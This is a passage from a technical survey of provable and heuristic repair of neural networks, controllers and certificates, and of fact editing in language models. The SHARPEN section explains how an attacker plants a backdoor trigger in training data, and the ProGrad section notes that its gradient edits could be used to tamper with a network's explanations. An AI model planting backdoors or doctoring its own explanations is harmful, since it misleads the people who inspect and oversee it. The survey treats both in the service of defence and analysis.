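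- While the connection is locked, neither device has access.
- The two devices never have access at the same time.

Each rule is reasonable, but no arbiter can meet all four if a user locks the connection forever while a device is waiting. The original specification is realisable because it assumes that the connection is never locked. If someone does lock it, the arbiter no longer has to keep any of its guarantees, even the last one.

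An earlier repair method removed the assumption along with the guarantee about locked connections, so the resulting arbiter could ignore the lock. Georgescu and colleagues prefer to weaken the assumption from "never locked" to "always eventually unlocked". The arbiter can then wait for the lock to open, and the specification keeps all four guarantees. Their method searches for many such repairs and ranks them. In their five case studies, it found repairs that kept every original guarantee.

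A repair that keeps every guarantee can still weaken the specification. Another repair that Georgescu and colleagues describe assumes that the connection is unlocked whenever a device has access. This is logically equivalent to the guarantee that no device has access while the connection is locked, so the specification assumes what it was supposed to guarantee. Read literally, it would allow an arbiter to give access during a lock, because the assumption would then be false. Georgescu and colleagues warn that engineers may choose assumptions to make synthesis succeed instead of to describe the real environment.

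The arbiter's rules are written in GR(1), the restricted assumption-and-guarantee form that GR1Mine learns from traces. Synthesis takes polynomial time for this form but doubly exponential time for unrestricted linear temporal logic. Doubly exponential work can grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, which is about four billion at n = 5.

Sometimes a specification is realisable, but the system that engineers already have can no longer meet it. Andrew, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample-Guided Interval Weakening*, consider a lift that must arrive within 30 seconds of a call but now runs on a slower backup motor. Their method turns the counterexample loop around and changes the specification instead of the system. If a model checker finds a run in which the lift takes 45 seconds, the method extends the limit to 45 and checks again. It might then find a run of 60 seconds, extend the limit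 once more, and find no further violations. Andrew and colleagues proved that the method returns the tightest limit the system can meet, or shows that no limit would work. Whether 60 seconds is acceptable remains a question for the people who use the lift. (A worn motor can also invalidate a certificate, which engineers then have to repair or replace.)

### When nobody knows a short program

The main objection to synthesis is that engineers turn to neural networks when they don't know a compact program for the task. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, connect this with the "bitter lesson" of AI research, which is that methods that exploit more data and computation tend to beat those that build in human knowledge. They observe that learned robot controllers are useful because of their complexity, which also seems to limit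 how much confidence anyone can have in them.

The successes so far fit this objection. Michaud and colleagues chose tasks that a small network could learn, many of which have simple known algorithms. VIPER's trees for Pong took the positions of the ball and paddle as input, not screen pixels. For a pedestrian detector, a small tree would probably be inaccurate, and an accurate one might be too large to read or verify. Pedestrian detection also has no complete specification for a tree to meet.

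Certificates avoid part of the problem, because the controller can remain a network and only the certificate has to be simple enough to check. But the verifier still has to analyse the network, the certificate and the system's equations together. Even the cart, whose state has only four numbers, took 21 hours. A small 100-by-100-pixel greyscale image has 10,000 numbers, and no one has equations for how they change as a car drives.

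Engineers can instead synthesise a small component around the network, such as a brake rule or a shield that blocks unsafe actions. Its specification can refer to distances and speeds, although the sensors that measure them may depend on a learned model. Replacing the network itself would require a short program that does the same task, and for most tasks that networks do well, nobody knows whether such a program exists.

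## How can a faulty network be repaired with a proof?

An engineer whose network violates a property usually wants to keep the network and remove the fault. Retraining the network with the inputs it gets wrong added can take days or weeks and requires the original data, which may be private or lost. Fine-tuning, which continues training on only the inputs it gets wrong, is faster but tends to make the network less accurate on other inputs. Neither method guarantees that the fault will disappear.

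Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, defined repair as an optimisation problem instead. Let θ stand for all the weights and biases of a network N, P for a set of inputs, and Q for the outputs that the property allows on those inputs. The task is to find new weights θ′ that

minimise ‖θ′ − θ‖ while N(x; θ′) lies in Q for every x in P

Here ‖θ′ − θ‖ is the size of the change, for example the sum of the changes to the individual weights. In point repair, P is a finite list, such as 100 misclassified photographs. In polytope repair, P contains infinitely many inputs. A polytope is a region with flat sides, such as a polygon or a box. In one dimension it is an interval, like the distances from 0 to 0.3 in the braking example.

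The proof covers only the inputs in P, so researchers also test the repaired network on other inputs. They report two differences in accuracy:

drawdown = accuracy before − accuracy after, on inputs unlike those in P

generalisation = accuracy after − accuracy before, on inputs outside P but similar to it

A good repair has low drawdown and high generalisation. Both figures depend on which test inputs the researchers choose, and neither comes with a guarantee. Low drawdown alone is not enough. A lookup table that returns the stored right answer for each of the 100 photographs is a perfect point repair with no drawdown, but its generalisation is zero because the network still gets the 101st photograph wrong.

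Thakur's group at the University of California, Davis, has developed four methods for provable repair: PRDNN, APRNN, PREPARED and ProGrad. The group also ran the experiments that compare these methods with others.

### The cheapest repair of the brake

The braking network computes h = ReLU(0.8 − 2x) and y = wh + b, with w = 1 and b = 0. It should output at least 0.5 whenever x is at most 0.3. Suppose that a repair may change only w and b. As x goes from 0 to 0.3, h falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.2, and y changes in a straight line with h. If y is high enough at both ends, it is therefore high enough everywhere in between, and the infinitely many distances reduce to two conditions:

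0.8w + b ≥ 0.5

0.2w + b ≥ 0.5

The repair should minimise |w − 1| + |b|, the total change to w and b. With an extra variable for each absolute value, this becomes a linear program, the problem of minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, which standard solvers handle efficiently. The solver returns w = 1 and b = 0.3, a total change of 0.3. Raising w alone would require w = 2.5, a change of 1.5.

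No smaller repair exists, but the car now brakes with a force of 0.3 on an empty road, as it did after the gradient steps in training. Measuring the repair's size by the larger of the two changes instead of their sum doesn't help much. The smallest repair is then w = 1.25 and b = 0.25, and the car still brakes on an empty road.

As in synthesis, the specification has to cover the empty road. Suppose the engineer adds the rule that y must be at most 0.1 whenever x is at least 0.6. Since h is zero there, b can be at most 0.1, and the smallest repair becomes w = 2 and b = 0.1. The network then outputs exactly 0.5 at x = 0.3 and 0.1 on an empty road.

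But at x = 0, the force is now 1.7, more than twice what it was. If the brakes can't press harder than 1, the engineer needs a third rule, that y is never above 1. The solver then reports that no repair exists, because keeping b at 0.1 or less forces w to be at least 2, and so no values of w and b satisfy all three rules. The quality of a repair depends on its specification, because the solver may change anything that the specification leaves out.

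### Why earlier layers are harder

Changing the first layer would solve the problem, but its weights also determine where the ReLU switches off. Suppose the engineer replaces 0.8 − 2x with 0.8 − x. At x = 0.3 the network now outputs 0.5, as it should, but the ReLU switches off at x = 0.8 instead of x = 0.4. The car therefore brakes with a force of 0.2 at x = 0.6, where it did not brake before.

In a network with hundreds of ReLUs, changing one early weight can switch different ReLUs on or off for different inputs. Each switch changes the linear formula for the output, so the output no longer depends on the weight in a simple way. Even repairing a single layer is NP-hard. Goldberger and colleagues tackled this problem directly in 2020, using a verifier. According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, this method had repaired only three points of an ACAS Xu network after running for a few days.

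### PRDNN: separating the switches from the values

PRDNN, Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, makes two copies of the network. For each input, the first copy determines which ReLUs are on, and its weights never change. The second copy computes the output using those on-off states, and the repair changes one of its layers. Changing that layer doesn't affect the states, so the output depends linearly on the layer's weights, and the repair is again a linear program.

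For the brake, the first copy keeps 0.8 − 2x, so the switch stays at x = 0.4. A cheapest change to the first layer of the second copy that satisfies all three rules gives

y = 1 − (5/3)x for x below 0.4, and y = 0 beyond it

The force is 1 at contact, 0.5 at x = 0.3 and 0 on a clear road, but it jumps from 0.33 to 0 at x = 0.4. An ordinary ReLU network is continuous and can't represent this jump, so the result is a new kind of network.

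Point repair with PRDNN works for almost any activation function, but polytope repair requires piecewise-linear ones such as ReLU. PRDNN divides each polytope into the regions where the network is linear and applies the property at the corners of every region. It checks shared corners once for each region because the output may jump at the boundary. Large networks have far too many regions to list in many dimensions, so Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired only lines and two-dimensional slices.

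They first tried point repair on SqueezeNet, an image classifier with about 728,000 parameters. It classified 93.6% of ordinary photographs from nine ImageNet classes correctly, but only 18.6% of 752 photographs from a collection that image classifiers often get wrong. PRDNN found a repair that corrected all 752 in seven of the ten layers they tried. It proved that two layers had no such repair and ran out of time on the remaining layer. The best repair took eight and a half minutes and had a drawdown of 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning until all 752 were right took between 82 and 153 minutes, depending on the settings, and had a drawdown of 13 to 15 points.

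This comparison somewhat favours PRDNN. Sotoudeh and Thakur chose the layer with the lowest drawdown on the same photographs they used to report drawdown, and trying every layer in turn took more than four hours.

PRDNN then repaired a small network that reads handwritten digits. The repaired network had to classify every image correctly on 100 lines, each running from a clear image to a foggy version of it through every strength of fog in between. PRDNN reduced these lines to 16,024 corners, and repairing the second layer took 11 minutes. Accuracy on other foggy digits rose by 43 points, from 19.5%, and accuracy on clear digits fell by 2.4 points. With well-chosen settings, fine-tuning took under two seconds, raised accuracy on foggy digits by 60 points and lowered accuracy on clear digits by 3.2 points, but it gave no guarantee for the lines. With a different learning rate, it lowered accuracy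 on clear digits by 31 points.

The last test used an ACAS Xu network that violates Property 8, which allows either of two advisories. A linear program can't express this "or", so at each corner Sotoudeh and Thakur required whichever of the two advisories the faulty network already preferred. They also repaired the network only on ten flat slices through the property's five-dimensional region. The repair took 21 seconds, broke none of 5,466 correct test points and fixed 5,176 of 5,466 counterexamples outside the slices. Fine-tuning fixed slightly more counterexamples but broke 650 of the correct points. PRDNN's repair left 290 counterexamples, so the network still violated Property 8 outside the slices.

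### APRNN: keeping the original architecture

A network with two copies takes longer to run and doesn't fit directly into tools made for ordinary networks. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) presented APRNN, a repair method that changes only the original network's parameters.

Repairing an ordinary network at the corners of a polytope is not enough, because a ReLU may switch on or off inside the polytope. Tao and colleagues give an example in which the output must stay between 0 and 0.4 for every input from 1.5 to 3. After the network is repaired at the two endpoints, it outputs 0.35 at 1.5 and 0.4 at 3, but 0.53 at 2.

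APRNN therefore adds conditions on the ReLUs. It picks a reference input for each polytope and requires every ReLU to be in the same state at all corners as at the reference input. The network is then linear across the whole polytope, so it is enough for the outputs at the corners to be correct. To keep these conditions linear, each step changes the weights of only one layer and the biases of that layer and later ones. APRNN can first adjust earlier layers until the network is linear on the polytope, and then repair the output.

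For the brake, the ReLU must be on from 0 to 0.3 and off from 0.6 to 1, but it may switch anywhere in between. With the same numbers as before, h = ReLU(1 − (5/3)x), w = 1 and b = 0 satisfy all three rules. This time the ReLU itself switches at x = 0.6, so the force falls to zero without a jump.

The extra conditions can rule out a repair that exists, because the property doesn't require the network to be linear over each polytope. Engineers can get around this by choosing other reference inputs or by dividing a polytope into smaller ones.

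Tao and colleagues compared APRNN with PRDNN, with a lookup table, and with REASSURE, which adds a small correcting network for each faulty linear region. Each method had to repair a nine-layer network, with most layers 200 neurons wide, so that it classified 100 foggy images of digits correctly.

| Method | Drawdown (points) | Generalisation (points) | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| APRNN | 1.4 | 24.7 | 372 s |
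| PRDNN | 3.9 | 6.6 | 15 s |
| REASSURE | 0 | 0 | 15,356 s |
| Lookup table | 0 | 0 | under 1 s |

REASSURE can also make networks much larger. In another test, it enlarged one from about 150,000 parameters to 318 million, and the repaired network took a minute to classify one image.

APRNN also repaired 50 misclassified photographs in each of two much larger classifiers, ResNet152 (60 million parameters) and VGG19 (144 million). Repairing each network took about an hour, with drawdowns of 1.3 and 0.7 points. PRDNN ran out of memory on both. In a similar test with 50 foggy photographs, accuracy on the same photographs with lighter or heavier fog rose by 19 and 23 points.

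For a polytope repair, Tao and colleagues took five foggy images of an 8, rotated each to seven angles between −30° and 30°, and required the network to classify every blend of an image's seven versions as an 8. APRNN made the repair in 59 seconds with no loss of accuracy on clear digits. The proof doesn't cover most real rotations, because blending two rotated images doesn't produce the image rotated to an angle between them. The researchers tested real rotations separately, in steps of one degree, and accuracy rose from 36% to 99%. But both generalisation tests contained only eights, and the drawdown test contained no foggy images, so none of the tests would have detected it if the repaired network misclassified other foggy digits as eights.

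The largest claim is for an ACAS Xu network, which APRNN repaired in 102 seconds so that it provably satisfies five safety properties everywhere they apply. Tao and colleagues did this by dividing the properties' full input regions into 27,600 small polytopes. PRDNN had repaired only slices of those regions. However, Tao and colleagues do not report drawdown for this repair, and properties such as Property 3 leave much of the network's behavior unconstrained.

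APRNN has two main limits:

- It has to list the corners of each polytope, and a box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ of them. Allowing just 16 pixels of an image to vary gives 65,536 corners, and such a repair took more than three and a half hours. A digit image has 784 pixels.
- It works poorly with curved activation functions. With GELU, which most transformers use, repairing 100 foggy digits had a drawdown of 42 points and a generalisation of only 14. With Hardswish, both figures were about 25. Hardswish is linear only below −3 and above 3, so APRNN has to push every neuron it constrains out of the range in between, which probably explains much of the damage.

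### PREPARED: bounds instead of corners

*Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) removed the need to list corners. Its method, PREPARED, calculates a range for each value in the network, as a verifier does. The weights are fixed during verification, but PREPARED is still solving for them, so it has to express the ranges in terms of unknown weights.

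For the brake, h lies between 0.2 and 0.8 for all distances up to 0.3. Let v be a lower bound on wh. Whatever w turns out to be, v is valid if

v ≤ 0.2w and v ≤ 0.8w

Since y is at least v + b, the property holds if v + b ≥ 0.5. All these conditions are linear in v, w and b, and the optimal solution is again w = 1 and b = 0.3. A neuron with 784 inputs needs four such conditions per input, two for its lower bound and two for its upper bound. The total is 3,136 conditions, whereas the box has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners.

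After the first layer that PREPARED edits, the ranges depend on unknown weights. Multiplying them by more unknown weights would make the constraints nonlinear, so PREPARED changes only the biases in later layers. It can express the upper bound of a ReLU exactly, but the lower bound would need an "or", so it uses a looser linear bound there. Every repair it finds is still sound, but it may miss a repair that exists or return one that is larger than necessary.

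Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on networks and properties from the 2022 verification competition. PREPARED repaired all 423 cases in which a network violated a property, most within 10 seconds and the slowest in 45. For comparison, they built two methods that alternate between editing the network and checking it with a verifier. With a limit of ten minutes per case, the version that trains with the differentiable logic DL2 succeeded in 185 cases and the version that uses APRNN in 117. When a network had to satisfy all of its properties at once, PREPARED succeeded in 62 of 66 cases, compared with 45 for the DL2 version and 48 for the APRNN version.

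These figures measure how often PREPARED can satisfy a property, not whether the repaired networks were still useful. A network that gives the same output for every input can satisfy many of these properties, including robustness. The competition supplies no data for measuring accuracy, so Tao and Thakur couldn't measure drawdown. They also left out three of the competition's 15 benchmarks, two because PREPARED's software did not support an activation function and one because the calculation ran out of memory.

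A test on CIFAR-10 did measure accuracy, using a network with 17 million parameters and 50 foggy images that it misclassified. The repaired network had to classify each image correctly even if every pixel changed by up to 0.5/255, a very small amount. SABR and STAPS are certified training methods. The fourth column shows the number of correct answers on the same images with lighter or heavier fog.

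| Method | Images proved robust | Accuracy on ordinary images | Other fog levels correct | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0 of 50 | 79.2% | – | – |
| PREPARED | 50 of 50 | 75.3% | 189 of 200 | 88 s |
| DL2 with verifier | 50 of 50 | 73.6% | 197 of 200 | 4,780 s |
| SABR with verifier | 50 of 50 | 57.1% | 200 of 200 | 38 s |
| STAPS with verifier | 50 of 50 | 57.4% | 197 of 200 | 15 s |
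| APRNN | 5 of 50 | 79.0% | 113 of 200 | 20 s |

PREPARED lost four points of accuracy, the least of any method that repaired all 50 images. On TinyImageNet, with a network three times as large, it lost only 0.7 points but got just 149 of the 200 other foggy images right. The two certified training methods got more than 190 right but lost about eight points of accuracy.

PREPARED also edited a 12-layer version of BERT, a language model, that classifies sentences as positive or negative. The goal was to make the model provably robust to tiny changes on 66 sentences. A verifier could already prove this for 60 of them. PREPARED fixed the other six in 16 minutes, and accuracy fell from 84.1% to 83.5%. Tao and Thakur used only sentences that the verifier could handle, so the result is weak evidence about other sentences.

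In another experiment, they trained a network to predict the flow of rock in the Earth's mantle and then edited it so that its predictions conserve mass. The edit reduced violations of mass conservation from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹², the same level as in the simulation that supplied the data. But it also almost doubled the average prediction error, from 0.26% to 0.50%.

Tao and Thakur did not release PREPARED's code because of intellectual property restrictions, so the results are harder to check. They also note that it may be impossible to write a formal property for something like a chatbot's safety.

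### ProGrad: constraining gradients

Some requirements concern how quickly the output changes when the input does. The gradient of a network measures this for each input value. For distances below 0.4, the gradient of the original brake is −2w. The repair with w = 2 therefore doubled it from −2 to −4, so the force now changes twice as fast as the car approaches an obstacle. An engineer who wants a smoother ride could require 2w ≤ 3, which is another linear condition. (It would rule out this repair.)

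*Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) extended the idea to larger networks with a method called ProGrad. As in APRNN, conditions on the ReLUs fix each one as on or off at a given input. The gradient is then a product of weight matrices. If only one of these matrices may change, the gradient depends linearly on its weights, and a linear program can find the smallest edit. ProGrad usually edits only the last few layers, so the size of the linear program depends mainly on those layers. ProGrad handles finite lists of inputs but not polytopes.

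Most of their experiments concerned explanations. Grad-CAM, a common method for explaining image classifiers, uses gradients to produce a heat map of the parts of an image that influenced the answer. Tao and Thakur took 1,000 noisy photographs that ResNet152 misclassified and required each one's heat map to match that of its clean version to within 0.05 at every pixel. Before the edit, 31% of pixels met this requirement. The best of three fine-tuning methods raised the share to 34%, while ProGrad raised it to 100% in just under four hours. ProGrad's edit lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 78.3% to 77.4%. It had much less effect on the heat maps of 4,000 similar photographs with different amounts of noise, where the share of pixels within a looser tolerance of 0.1 rose from 33% to 42%.

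They also edited two small language models, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters and Qwen3 with 1.7 billion. Each had misclassified certain sentences when labeling them positive or negative. A method called integrated gradients scores how much each token (a word or part of a word) contributed to an answer. ProGrad had to make each small model's scores match those of a larger model from the same family that classified the sentences correctly. The table shows the results for 100 sentences and a tolerance of 0.05.

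| Model and method | Token scores that match | Accuracy on other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, before editing | 25% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.2, fine-tuning | 53% | 49.1% |
| Llama 3.2, ProGrad | 100% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3, before editing | 27% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3, fine-tuning | 30% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3, ProGrad | 100% | 88.2% |

The edits took 9 minutes for Llama and 28 for Qwen. The fine-tuned Llama model's low accuracy is weak evidence against fine-tuning, because Tao and Thakur chose its settings to give the best match between scores, not for accuracy. Llama was also only a little better than guessing before any editing.

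The guarantee covers the scores on these 100 sentences. It doesn't show that the smaller model now judges them for the same reasons as the larger one, because the edit directly changes the numbers people would use to check. Tao and Thakur warn that someone could use ProGrad to tamper with a network's explanations.

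## What does a repair change outside its specification?

When PRDNN corrected a network's outputs on 752 photographs, the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.3 points. PRDNN's proof did not cover those ordinary photographs. Many repair methods come with no proof even for the inputs they target. Other methods change controllers, where one new action can alter every later state, or language models, where one new fact should alter the answers to other questions.

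### Finding the neurons to blame

Heuristic repair usually starts by ranking neurons by how much they contribute to a fault, then searches for better weights for the highest-ranked ones. CARE, a method from 2022, ranks neurons by their causal effect, which is roughly how much the network's misbehaviour changes on average when one neuron is set to different values. Vares and Johnson (2025), in *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair*, say that CARE's search is slow and that there is a trade-off between fixing the fault and keeping accuracy. They also describe CCBR, which is based on what the network would have done if a neuron had behaved differently. It too sometimes reduces accuracy, and its value for larger networks is uncertain.

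*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents SHARPEN, which ranks neurons by Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players who act together. Suppose a hidden trigger in an image raises a wrong class's score by 1 when neurons p and q both respond to it, by 0.2 when only p does, and by 0.4 when only q does. If p responds first, it adds 0.2 and q adds the other 0.8. If q responds first, it adds 0.4 and p adds 0.6. Averaged over both orders, p gets 0.4 and q gets 0.6. A large network has far too many orders to try, so SHARPEN uses a fast approximation.

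SHARPEN compares these values in the faulty network and a clean one, and selects the neurons that differ most. It then tries batches of random changes to their weights, keeps the best ones, and samples the next batch around them. It scores each change mainly on how well it removes the fault and keeps accuracy, with smaller penalties for unusual activity and large changes.

Sun and colleagues tested this on backdoors. An attacker creates a backdoor by adding images with a trigger to the training data, so that the network later assigns any image with the trigger to a class the attacker chose. The table shows percentage changes from the faulty network for the simplest trigger, a small patch of pixels.

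| Network | Method | Success of the attack | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | SHARPEN | −99.1% | −0.6% |
| VGG13 | APRNN | −98.2% | −10.3% |
| VGG13 | CARE | −97.9% | −13.4% |
| ResNet18 | SHARPEN | −99.9% | +7.0% |
| ResNet18 | APRNN | −98.6% | −5.2% |
| ResNet18 | CARE | −100% | −5.6% |
| VGG16 | SHARPEN | −99.8% | −11.3% |
| VGG16 | APRNN | −88.2% | −0.1% |
| VGG16 | CARE | 0% | −2.7% |

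SHARPEN took 80 seconds on average, while the provable method APRNN took 11 minutes and CARE almost four hours. The ranking of neurons matters, since the attack's success fell by only 0.5% when Sun and colleagues adjusted random neurons in VGG13 instead.

SHARPEN needs a clean network for comparison, and in the backdoor experiments this was the same network before the attack. An engineer who still had that network could go back to it. The image experiments also did not compare SHARPEN with plain fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the ranking and search justify the extra effort.

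Another experiment repaired networks against adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause errors. The attack's success fell by 95% on VGG13 and 99.8% on ResNet18, while accuracy fell by less than 1%. The test images came from the same collection of successful attacks as the images used for the repair, so the experiment shows that the repair transfers to other images of the same kind. A new attack on the repaired network might still succeed.

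*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) leaves the weights alone and changes the neurons' outputs while the network runs. It records how information flows through the network on normal and adversarial inputs, looks for neurons and connections that behave differently, and modifies them or switches them off. Changes to a single layer improved accuracy under attack by 55% on average, and switching off one neuron sometimes improved it by 20%.

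### Alternating between repair and verification

A verifier can supply the missing proof. Counterexample-guided repair applies the synthesis loop to an existing model. A repair step finds the smallest change that corrects every counterexample found so far, and a verifier then searches for another.

This loop, too, may never end. Suppose the repair step can change only the bias b of the braking network. If the verifier returns the worst counterexample, x = 0.3, the repair step sets b to 0.3 and the loop ends. But if the counterexamples only approach 0.3, as they could in synthesis, b also approaches 0.3 without reaching it.

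Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, used a similar example to prove that the loop may run forever when the verifier returns an arbitrary counterexample. They also studied the case where it always returns the worst one.

| Model and property | Counterexample | Is the loop certain to end? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, linear property on a polytope | Worst | Yes |
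| Single ReLU neuron or linear classifier, linear property on a box | Worst | Yes |
| Neural network, bounded inputs | Worst | Unknown |
| Neural network, unbounded inputs | Worst | No |
| Any of these models | Any | No |

In the first two cases, a worst counterexample can always be found at a corner of the input region. The region has finitely many corners, so the loop must eventually terminate. In a whole network, the worst counterexample can lie anywhere inside the region and may move after every repair. This open case includes robustness and the ACAS Xu properties, which are the properties engineers usually want.

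If the loop ends, the result is optimal by the measure the repair step used, or locally optimal if each step finds only a local optimum. The repair can still have side effects, such as the car braking on an empty road.

Boetius and colleagues compared verifiers that return any counterexample with verifiers that return the worst one, using 234 repair problems, and found that any counterexample worked well in practice. On the larger networks, the worst counterexamples often reduced the number of rounds, but finding them usually took longer than the extra rounds would have. Running a fast attack to look for counterexamples before the verifier took over made repair faster still.

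For linear regression, checking the corners directly avoids the loop. In a test on 100 small models that predict where a record is stored in a database, this direct method repaired 72% of the models to meet their specification under the stricter of two error limits, compared with 58% for the loop-based method SpecRepair. The direct method always finds a repair if one exists, so SpecRepair failed on some models that could be repaired.

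### When one action changes the rest of the run

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and can slow down by at most 5 metres per second every second. It needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from an obstacle, it hasn't crashed, but no action can prevent a crash. A repair has to change what the controller does before the car reaches that point.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that works backwards from such failures. It repairs controllers that divide the possible states into many small cells and choose one action for each cell.

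1. Starting from the initial states, calculate boxes that contain every state the system could reach at each step.
2. If a box leads to an unsafe state, look for another action that avoids it.
3. If there is none, go back one step and look for actions that keep the system safe for one step longer.
4. Combine the changes into one controller, then repeat the calculation from the first step they affect.

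If two changes require different actions in the same cell, ReachECO goes further back. Kresse and colleagues proved that the method always stops, because there are finitely many cells, actions and steps. Any controller it returns is safe for the stated period if the system's equations are right. The method can also return "unknown", because it uses boxes that are larger than the true sets of states and so may reject a repair that would work.

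On an adaptive cruise control task, ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved that they would never hit the car ahead. The table compares it with other methods. The "doomed" states are those from which a crash is unavoidable, and methods that are given them in advance have an easier task.

| Method | Knows the doomed states | Proved safe | Time | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 s | 8% |
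| Fine-tuning and verification, same type of controller | Yes | Yes | 25 s | 97% |
| Fine-tuning and verification, ReLU network | Yes | Yes | 1,760 s | 48% |
| REASSURE, ReLU network | Yes | Not checked | 88 s | 1% |
| ReachECO | No | Yes | 19 s | 13% |
| Fine-tuning on a temporal-logic rule | No | No | 47 s | 41% |

REASSURE changed the least, but the verifier couldn't handle the enlarged network it produced, and the network was also safer before the repair. ReachECO improved performance as well as safety, raising the controllers' average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. Fine-tuning on the temporal-logic rule made some controllers much worse at the task, and none of them was safe in every simulated run.

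In a spacecraft docking task, ReachECO certified three controllers in 15 to 65 minutes. One needed no changes, another needed changes to five cells, and the third needed changes to 3,309, less than 0.001% of all cells. In the last task, a car had to steer around two obstacles. The original controller had no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs, but verification failed at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the new controller passed. Some of these cells hardly ever came up in the simulations, and Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether they held rare dangers or the oversized boxes caused a false alarm.

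The number of changed cells is a poor guide to how much the system's behaviour will change. The controller acts as before in every other cell, but a car that passes through a changed cell may then follow a new path through unchanged ones. The proof covers collisions along that path, but comfort and speed need separate tests.

### Repairing a certificate around a new obstacle

A certificate can also become invalid when the controller hasn't changed, for example because a new obstacle appears. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, keep the old controller and barrier certificate everywhere except in a box around the obstacle. Inside the box, they try three repairs in turn:

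1. Change only the last layer of the certificate's network, using a linear program. The program checks a grid of points with a safety margin large enough to cover the states in between.
2. Adjust the controller as well.
3. Retrain both, but only for the box.

A final check makes sure that crossing the edge of the box can't turn a safe certificate value into an unsafe one.

The method succeeded on all four test systems, with five new obstacles in each. The table shows times in seconds for the first three obstacles. B1 and B2 are small standard control problems.

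| System | Full retraining, first obstacle | Repair, first obstacle | Repair, second | Repair, third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 | 68 | 14 | 14 |
| B2 | 1,310 | 50 | 54 | 11 |
| Mountain car | 1,114 | 322 | 29 | 29 |
| Pendulum | Failed | 932 | 83 | 86 |

For the second and third obstacles, retraining never finished within two hours. Lv and colleagues report that repair was 17.3 times faster on average where retraining succeeded, but this average covers only three cases, ranging from 3.5 to 26 times faster. Later repairs were usually quicker because they could start from an earlier repaired certificate. After five obstacles, the systems earned 16.2% less reward on average than the original controllers.

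On the mountain car and the pendulum, a box at 60% of the default scale was too small to allow a repair, while one at 140% was so hard to certify that the method had to retrain.

Lv and colleagues also compared repair with a shield, which checks and corrects actions while the system runs. Over 200 runs of B1 with three obstacles, the shield took 573 seconds and intervened 1,354 times. Repair took 96 seconds, all at the start, and led to a slightly higher reward. All of the repaired system's runs succeeded, compared with 97% of the shielded ones. If the shield takes about the same time in each run, repair takes less time overall after roughly 33 runs, so a shield would be faster for an obstacle that soon goes away. The repair's guarantee also assumes that the system has the obstacle's exact position and can predict exactly how its own state will change.

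### Editing facts in language models

Language model researchers usually call repair "editing", and the fault is typically a wrong or outdated fact. ROME (2022) identifies the layers that seem to store a fact and changes weights there. MEMIT (2023) extends this to many facts at once. Neither method proves that the edited model will give the new answer.

Papers on model editing commonly report success rates near 100%. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, suspected that the tests were too easy. They collected 19,249 questions, such as "To whom was Grete Stern married?", from three standard question-answering datasets and tried to correct the ones that a model got wrong, using six editing methods. On Llama 2, the average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier reports.

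Most of the difference came from two features of the usual test. The first is teacher forcing, in which the tester gives the model the correct answer up to that point before it produces each new token, so an early mistake can't affect later tokens. The second is that the tester cuts the model's answer off at the length of the correct one. An edited model that had learned who won the first Nobel Prize in physics wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" repeatedly, and the usual test would have counted this as correct.

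Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits in a row, as someone maintaining a model might. The table shows results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The last column shows how well the edits preserved the model's answers to unrelated questions.

| Method | One edit, usual test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 edits, realistic test | Unrelated answers after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
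| Fine-tuning | 100% | 56.0% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 100% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 7.2% | 10.4% |

On this model, ROME and MEMIT did somewhat better than fine-tuning after a single edit, though fine-tuning did slightly better on Llama 2. After 1,000 edits, fine-tuning kept the most new facts but destroyed almost everything else the test measured. GRACE stores its edits outside the model's weights, which protected unrelated answers, but the edits rarely worked.

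Later edits damage earlier ones. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five groups of 20, the first group's success rate fell sharply as they added the others. MEMIT did best when it made all its edits at once, but in the experiments with larger groups, no method reached 30% for 1,000 edits.

These tests leave out ripple effects. If an edit gives Grete Stern a different husband, the model should also name her when asked whom that man married. Yang and colleagues excluded such questions because they considered them tests of reasoning, so the model may contradict itself even after an edit they counted as successful. The models they tested are also old and small by current standards, and their comparison doesn't include newer editing methods designed to limit side effects.

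### A certificate of forgetting

Privacy law can require a company to delete someone's data, and the person may also want the data's influence removed from a model trained on it. *PRUNE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats this removal as a repair that makes the model wrong about the deleted record, reversing the usual goal. The method adds a small patch network, active only in the linear region around the record, that pushes the prediction towards a randomly chosen wrong class. A theorem guarantees that the patch changes the prediction for this record but not for the other training records. For larger deletions, the method uses one patch for several similar records and continues until it has changed a chosen share of the predictions.

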